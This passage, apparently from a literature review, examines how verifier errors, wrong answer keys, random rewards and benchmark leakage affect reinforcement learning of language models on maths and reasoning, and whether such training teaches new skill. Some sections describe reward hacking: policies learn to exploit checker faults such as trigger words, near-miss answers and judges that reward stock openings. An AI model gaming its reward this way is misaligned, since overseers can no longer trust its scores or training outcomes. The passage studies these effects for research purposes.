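In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn from a reward that is often wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0, which made J 0.2. The model's MATH-500 score still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which made J zero, training failed.

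This result may not carry over to other models. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. MATH-500 may also make noisy training look more effective than it is, since a close relative of the Qwen model improves on it even with random rewards.

El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses from milder noise. With error rates of exactly 0.1 and 0.2, Qwen3-0.6B reached 69.4% on GSM8K instead of 74.3%, and Qwen3-4B reached 39.5% on MATH instead of 52.2%. Llama-3.2-3B, on the other hand, lost less than two points on MATH. Two features of their training help to explain the difference from Lv's result. One is that they used a KL penalty, which Lv and colleagues did not. Random errors shrink the reward but not the penalty, and maximising

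J × E[r\*] − β × KL

is the same as maximising

E[r\*] − (β / J) × KL

so with J = 0.7 the penalty acts as if it were 43% heavier. Training then settles closer to the starting model, however long it runs. The other is that they left out clipping, the usual cap on how far a single update can move the policy. In a short test on Llama-3.2-1B, restoring it raised accuracy under the same noise from 51.3% to about 57%, so some of the damage came from the training set-up.

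It also matters whether the errors affect single answers or the whole group of answers to a question. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to do little more than slow training. But in experiments by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a run with no added errors, while reversing them for 10% of single answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward, and reversing every reward in such a group leaves them equal. Reversing the rewards for single answers makes them differ in many of these groups, and the policy then updates on pure noise.

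### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key is systematic, since the verifier rewards the same wrong answer every time the policy writes it. Suppose the key contains a mistake the policy often makes. Of eight attempts, two are right, three make the mistake in the key and three make other mistakes. The verifier rejects both right answers and rewards three of the six wrong ones, so for this question the false-negative rate is 1, the false-positive rate is 0.5 and J is −0.5. Each time the question comes up, training pushes the policy away from the right answer, even if J is well above zero over the whole dataset.

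In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on incorrect labels of this kind, and it did 8% to 10% worse on maths benchmarks than one trained on clean data. Earlier work had reported that models learn about as well from entirely wrong labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang traced this to right answers among the supposedly wrong ones. When they built their own labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers and these were re-checked, 16.4% were correct.

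Gupta and Joshi report that, across five benchmarks, the loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. At the low end, the loss is no worse than with random flips, but these errors don't cancel, so there is less reason to expect longer training to make up for them. Real human annotation mistakes do similar damage. Training on data that contained them lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% on a task that turns questions into database queries.

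### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built faults into an otherwise perfect checker. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, so the researchers could compare the reward the checker gave with the true one throughout training. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which initially solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems.

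| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a harmless word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a word tied to a bad habit | 0.6% | 2.0% |

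The false negatives tied to a format did little harm because the policy learned to avoid that format. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. Random errors did little harm to the Qwen model and rather more to OLMo. For OLMo, random false negatives did more damage than random false positives. Rad and colleagues found the opposite, so neither kind of random error is always worse.

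Exploitable false positives are far more harmful. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly all of the policy's answers fell within the accepted range after about 50 steps. All the answers in each group then received the same reward, so learning stopped. The word triggers worked less directly. The policy adopted the style of answering that went with the word, rather than only adding the word to its usual solutions. Accuracy stalled with the harmless word, which went with ordinary working, but collapsed with the other, which went with answers that imitated a computer program and invented its output.

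Egashira and colleagues predict which of these will happen using the *conditional advantage*, which is the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. In the group of eight with two right answers, a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58. They tried 51 short phrases as triggers, each in its own training run. Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm.

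The checker's error rate alone would not have predicted these results. When the researchers halved the range of accepted answers, so that the checker accepted only overestimates or only underestimates, its initial false-positive rate fell but the trained policy got worse, apparently because the policy learned to miss in one direction. And when the worst trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. This fits the expected rewards. A trigger that always works gives a reward of 1 per answer, more than a policy will ever average by doing the sums, while one that works half the time gives about 0.5, less than a policy gets by answering 86% of the sums correctly.

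The run that ended at 85.6% and the one that ended at 0.6% differed only in their checker. This is strong evidence for Pan, Liang and Lin's view that the reward is central, and the same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. But which of the checker's errors affect training also depends on what the policy writes. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word that had made training fail for the base models, so the checker's fault did not affect its training.

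Errors in real verifiers have the same variety of effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge wrongly rewarded stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became one such opening. With another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, the incomplete tests in MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently never learned to produce them reliably.

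These differences explain most of the apparent conflict in the literature. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, by Plesner and colleagues, mostly concerns random flips, while Zhu and Kang, who call noisy data destructive, studied answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes. The total collapses come from false positives that the policy could trigger. However, the type of error does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B failed at a noise level that Qwen models tolerated.

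### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows the two error rates, a simple formula removes the bias:

corrected reward = (emitted reward − ρ₊) / J

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.286 and a reward of 0 to −0.143. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as they would without noise. The correction has no effect in plain GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without noise. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it can use the correction unchanged.

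Under Dr. GRPO with those rates, the correction raised GSM8K accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 59.8% to 71.0% for Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.2-1B reached only 65.7% with clean rewards, so the correction must do something besides remove noise. It also multiplies every advantage by 1 / 0.7, which gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty and may partly explain the higher score.

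With real reward models, the researchers first estimated the error rates on a fifth of the data. The largest gain was 6.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B with the strict maths reward model described above. On code, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. The method assumes that errors occur at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested it against exploitable false positives. A related correction failed on labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

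### What accuracy leaves out

The rewards discussed so far mark an answer as right or wrong, but a reward model scores it on a scale. The model's accuracy is usually measured as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this distance can matter more than the order. The paper adds a second measure, *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt.

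Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, fair or poor answer. A flat reward model ranks all three correctly but gives them nearly the same score. An uneven one spreads its scores widely but ranks the poor answer above the fair one.

| Answer | Flat model: score | Score − mean | GRPO advantage | Uneven model: score | Score − mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.52 | +0.02 | +1.22 | 0.90 | +0.50 | +1.40 |
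| Fair | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.84 |
| Poor | 0.48 | −0.02 | −1.22 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.56 |

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the less accurate model pushes the policy towards the good answer 25 times as hard as the flat model does. Under the flat model, almost any change to the policy leaves the expected reward about the same, so the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Here the variances differ by a factor of 475, so the lower bound is about eight times as high for the flat model.

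They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO, a method that compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt without dividing by their standard deviation. One large reward model served as the true reward, and they made a second version of it that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. Training on this perfectly accurate version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Over the first couple of epochs, training on an inaccurate reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate models levelled off earlier and sometimes reversed as the policy began to hack them.

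GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which almost eliminates the 25-fold difference in the example. The good answer's advantage becomes +1.22 under the flat model and +1.40 under the uneven one. More generally, the division cancels any rescaling that applies equally to all answers to a prompt. The theorem still describes RLOO and Dr. GRPO, but a flat reward model handicaps GRPO less than the theorem suggests.

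However, the division can also amplify a reward model's errors. If a real reward model gives scores this close together, an error of 0.03 is enough to reverse the order of two answers, and GRPO then gives the wrong order full weight. The division also can't help when all the scores are identical, as they nearly were once the arithmetic checker accepted almost everything.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model that separates the typical answers of one policy may give nearly the same score to all of another's. In further experiments with public reward models, Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy, so a leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy alone cannot show which one is best for training a given policy. Accuracy is a better guide when the reward model is used to pick among finished answers,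 because a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice for that task, however close its scores are. Accuracy still matters in training. The reward model that spread its scores most widely produced the largest rise in training reward for every policy, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

### What a better verifier buys

Most maths checkers err by rejecting right answers, so the obvious remedy is a verifier that recognises more of them. Gupta and Joshi list results for three such verifiers. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers that the rule-based checker rejects, added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6% longer. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. xVerify is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers, but it added only 0.8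 points when used as a training reward.

These small gains roughly match what the analysis of random errors would predict. A checker that accepts almost no wrong answers and 90% of right ones already has a J of about 0.9, so perfecting it strengthens the signal by only about a tenth. Better checkers should help more on science questions, where rule-based checkers reject around half of the right answers. But a more accurate verifier can also make training worse if it introduces false positives that the policy can trigger. One fine-tuned judge was more accurate than rule-based checking on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to hack it, and the training reward diverged from the true reward after about 450 steps.

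Replacing a poor verifier with a better one can improve the policy, but no single accuracy threshold fits all the results. Plesner and colleagues' policy reached a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Lv and colleagues found little difference between reward models that were 85% and 75% accurate on open-ended questions, while one that was 65% accurate produced a clearly worse policy. In another comparison, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

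Developers therefore need more than one accuracy figure to judge whether a verifier is good enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and testing any learned verifier for inputs that fool it. It is unclear how far the published figures apply to frontier models, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy use a Qwen model, and the policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. A stronger policy would probably be less affected by random noise, but it might also find exploitable errors that these small models never reached.

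## Does the reward teach new reasoning or bring out what the model could already do?

Lv and colleagues' Qwen model improved almost as much on MATH-500 with rewards that were often wrong as it did with the usual rewards. It is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from such a poor signal, so it probably knew most of it already. If reinforcement learning mainly gets a model to use what it learned in pretraining, the base model limits how well it can reason, and the reward only helps it reach that limit. That possibility is the most serious challenge to Pan, Liang and Lin's view that the reward is central.

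### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers test this idea with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. They sample n answers to a problem, count the c right ones, and work out what share of all possible selections of k answers contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A benchmark score is the average over all problems. If two of eight answers are right, pass@1 is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) is the source of this estimator, which is correct on average. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.68 in this example and tends to be too low.

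Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.05, but its pass@256 is almost 1. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises twelvefold and pass@256 barely changes. So when a model's pass@1 rises across a benchmark and its pass@256 stays the same, training has probably made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Training can also lower pass@256. If it cuts the frequency of a rare solution from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 on that problem drops from 92% to 23%.

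Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for several model families and algorithms, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k and the base models at large k. The base models could also have produced the trained models' reasoning, judging by the probabilities they gave it. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, whereas *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, can add new ways of reasoning.

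Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found nearly the same crossing with two Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems. They sampled 512 answers to each problem before and after training with GRPO.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
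| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

The trained 4-billion-parameter model solved about as many problems in one attempt as its base model did in four (the base model's pass@4 was 20.8%). When both models had 256 attempts, the trained model no longer had an advantage. The training was still useful, because someone who receives 256 different answers doesn't know which one is right.

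The result also fits the way GRPO works, since a reward that only checks the answer gives the policy no learning signal on problems where all its attempts fail. But pass@k is a rough measure of reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model may guess some correctly in 256 attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite studies that judge the reasoning as well as the answer and view reinforcement learning more favourably.

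### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. The gain is surprising because, in the analysis of random verifier errors, such a reward has a J of zero and doesn't push the policy in any direction on average. Rewarding incorrect answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers in the right format raised it by 13.8 points.

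At face value, about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on whether the reward was correct. But Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

Part of the gain comes from an unfairly low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's question from the model's answer. Much of the apparent learning was the model getting used to the template, which only brought its accuracy back to what it had been without one. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, found that a seemingly irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt,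 almost as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat a base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen base model prompted with worked examples to the same model after reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Prompting therefore accounts for most of the gain on easy problems but a smaller part on hard ones.

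Du and colleagues also separated getting the answer right from formatting it correctly. Their reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper. After a short training run on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 23 points when grading also required the wrapper, but by only 5 points when it didn't. In this run, the reward mostly taught the model where to put its answer.

### Leaked test problems

MATH-500 is public, so its problems may have been in Qwen's pretraining data. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is very strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't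 yet show that random rewards work by bringing out what Qwen had memorized.

Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have seen, so they generated random arithmetic expressions from integers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. Because the answers often have many decimals, a right-or-wrong check would almost never have given a reward. They gave partial credit for close answers instead, so that 100.2 earned about 0.9 if the right answer was 100. With this reward the model improved steadily and ended above the best score it had previously reached in 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

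On this task, then, the reward had to be correct. The experiment is weaker evidence about MATH-500, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than leakage. A random reward might fail on the calculations simply because the model is bad at them.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the network. In a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with spurious rewards, they restored some of the weights in layers 18 to 20 to their values before that training. Accuracy on a set of MATH-500 problems that they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on problems from LiveMathBench did not change. In a more selective test, they weakened certain neurons only when a detector flagged a problem as probably memorised. This undid 19 of the 128 cases in which training had turned a wrong answer on MATH-500 into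 a right one.

These interventions show that some of the gains depend on memory, but 109 of the 128 gains remained. Either the model stores the answers elsewhere too, or many of the gains have another source. The classification of problems as leaked is also imprecise. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, yet the untrained model answered 78% of the set correctly in the layer test. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model was learning a better format.

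### Clipping and the strength of the model

Shao and colleagues had a different explanation, based on *clipping*, which usually keeps a token's probability within 20% of its old value in one round of updates. Once a token has moved past either limit, the algorithm ignores pushes that would move it further. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so upward pushes are never ignored. Random pushes therefore tend to favour tokens that were already likely. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this amplifies habits from pretraining, which in Qwen's case meant reasoning in the style of computer code.

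In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the role of clipping by switching it off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still often improved with random rewards. When clipping was on, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because the ordinary part is random and largely cancels out over many updates, while a small bias from clipping would add up.

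Greater confidence was another possible explanation for the accuracy gains, but it can't be the general cause. Clipping made the policy concentrate on fewer answers, which lowers its *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, and some earlier work had found that lower entropy improves accuracy. But without clipping, accuracy could still improve even though entropy rose.

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards because these rewards do them less harm. Suppose n of 16 attempts are right. True rewards would put the right answers above the group average by a total of n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards remove this whole advantage on average, so a model that is nearly always right loses little. But they also leave nothing to push the policy towards right answers. The argument is therefore a better explanation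 of why strong models train more smoothly than of why they improve.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show that random rewards can also improve models other than Qwen's maths models. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before its training broke down. This result doesn't rule out contamination, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the underlying Llama model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. But leaked problems alone are not enough to produce the gains, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen them, did not improve similarly.

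### The same rewards with different starting models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to probe models. They took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its pretraining and trained each with true rewards and, separately, with random ones. They tested the models on newly generated arithmetic word problems, whose answers the models could not have memorised.

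Early in pretraining, neither true nor random rewards helped. By the end of the main pretraining stage, true rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. The developers then began *mid-training*, which used more carefully selected, task-focused data. After only a little mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%, a gain that leaked answers cannot explain.

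The average gain of 26.8 points is misleading because it came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. Random rewards seem to let the policy drift, and from some starting points it often drifts into using a skill it already has.

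Mao and colleagues also isolated the effect of the starting model. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and one from early mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained an average of 13.7 points from one set of answers, while the earlier version gained 2.9. With another set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. The gains from true rewards also depend on the starting model. Two versions that both began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards.

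In another experiment, the researchers replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, one run's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what the model already knew.

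These results support the objection to Pan and colleagues but also limit it. Pretraining and mid-training determined whether the model could respond to reinforcement learning at all. Yet at the end of the main pretraining stage, the difference between a true reward and a random one was about 75 points. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute over random rewards unresolved because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. A Qwen model's good score on an old maths benchmark is weak evidence of the reward's quality. To show that a new reward works, researchers should compare it with a random one on new problems and with more than one family of models.

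### Evidence of new skill

If training only made a model's likeliest answers likelier, the same effect should be possible without training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each answer to the fourth power and rescales, so that likely answers become much likelier. On MATH-500, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement. The base model's probabilities evidently don't indicate which of its solutions are right, so training must get that information from elsewhere, and an accurate reward provides it.

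Reward training changes few of the model's token choices. Zhang and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. Accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the way to the trained model's accuracy. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but using a fixed rule to insert the word into the base model's solutions lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

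With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates the value of what it has learned, perhaps because its answers have become less varied. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues caution that these results do not prove that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could not produce.

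Du and colleagues found no new reasoning after a short training run. They picked out 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

Longer training appeared to work better. With another small Qwen model, progress had stopped because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was falling on a schedule. Du and colleagues restarted from that point with a constant learning rate and trained for 2,000 more steps. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest gain in reasoning. The gain is hard to attribute to the extra steps alone, because their results label the 30.0% as the base model's score, which would mean the gain includes the earlier training. They also didn't report pass@k for this run, so the model may again have been finding existing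 solutions more reliably. *ProRL* (2025), which Cai and colleagues cite, makes the stronger claim that long and carefully controlled training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Cai and colleagues tried to expand that range directly, with a curriculum. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model solved rarely or never. A teacher supplied worked solutions to 20 of these, and the model learned to imitate them. They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and ran the whole cycle three times. Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models had failed on 538 problems in total. After training, they could solve 226 of these, but the total number of unsolved problems was still 350, so they must have lost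 the ability to solve 38 others.

This is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but weak evidence that the reward is the cause. The worked solutions came from outside the model, and the main comparison doesn't include a model that learned from them without reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already said that a teacher can add new reasoning. The starting scores are also oddly low. Cai and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 at the first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Some problems may have been counted as unsolved because the model didn't finish its answer or format it correctly.

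The average change under ordinary GRPO is small, but individual results changed a lot in both directions. On AIME 2025, pass@256 for Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than with the curriculum. On MATH-500, pass@256 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore a tendency with exceptions, and the direction of the change seems to depend a good deal on the model.

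### Small models and frontier systems

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and problems with short answers. The distinction between selecting and learning becomes less clear as solutions get longer. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it could "already" solve anything. Suppose a proof depends on 50 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly 80% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises each success rate to 95%, the model completes the proof about once in 13 attempts, even though the base model could already make each decision correctly most of the time.

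Frontier systems trained partly by reinforcement learning now produce results far beyond anything in these experiments. By November 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require complete proofs. Experiments on small Qwen models therefore don't establish that reinforcement learning can only bring out answers the base model would have found within a few hundred samples.

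But we can't tell from such results how much of the ability came from the reward, because frontier systems also differ from the small models in size, pretraining data and the computation they can spend on a problem. To isolate the reward's effect, a developer would have to train the same frontier base model several times with the same data and computation, changing only the reward and using a random reward in one of the runs, and then compare pass@k on new problems.

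## Does reasoning learned under one reward carry over to other tasks?

A skill learned in training can carry over to harder problems of the same kind, to other subjects, and to the same task under changed wording or rules. Each can happen without the others. For example, a policy might solve puzzles of any size but fail when the moves are renamed. Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the task, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*.

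Pan and colleagues argue that the reward shapes how a model generalises. But most of the evidence comes from comparing reinforcement learning with *imitation*, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions and gets no reward. Besides the reward, these comparisons change who writes the solutions and usually how many there are.

### Changed rules and harder problems

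Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used imitation (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. In a navigation task, directions were compass points in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some imitation training, and used the same amount of computation.

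In the text version of the card game, success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with more imitation. In navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with imitation. The results were similar when the pictures changed. After training on black suits, the model's success with red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with imitation.

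Performance collapsed under imitation, but the card-game gain from reinforcement learning was small and depended on the set-up. The model could revise its answer after reading the verifier's comments. Training added 6.0 points under the new rule with ten rounds of checking, but only 0.5 with one round. Reinforcement learning also failed when it started directly from the base model, which did not follow the instructions, or from a model that had been given too much imitation training.

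In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and found a likely cause. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After training to imitate solutions that always called the moves up, down, left and right, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the move names in the prompt, because they never changed in training.

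They tried two remedies: giving the moves random names in each training example, and having the model imitate written reasoning instead of bare moves. The last two columns of the table each average three tests. The harder puzzles had a larger grid, a second box or both.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, moves only | 98% | 0% | 39% |
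| Imitation, moves only, varied names | 91% | 88% | 32% |
| Imitation, with reasoning | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| Imitation, with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 27% |

Varied names fixed the problem with wording but did not help with harder puzzles. Written reasoning helped with both.

Imitation beat reinforcement learning here, but it still depended on a reward. The reasoning the models imitated came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. The result also varied with the model and the task. When the card game used five cards instead of four, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 37% of the time after reinforcement learning and 23% after the best kind of imitation.

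### Other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems and tested them on other subjects. They trained the first to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and the second with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
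|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting hallucinations) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both copies improved at science and planning, but the one trained by imitation got worse at programming and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, although those models differ in many other ways.

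Some of these scores probably reflect the format of the answers more than knowledge. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score around 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is probably not answering in the required format.

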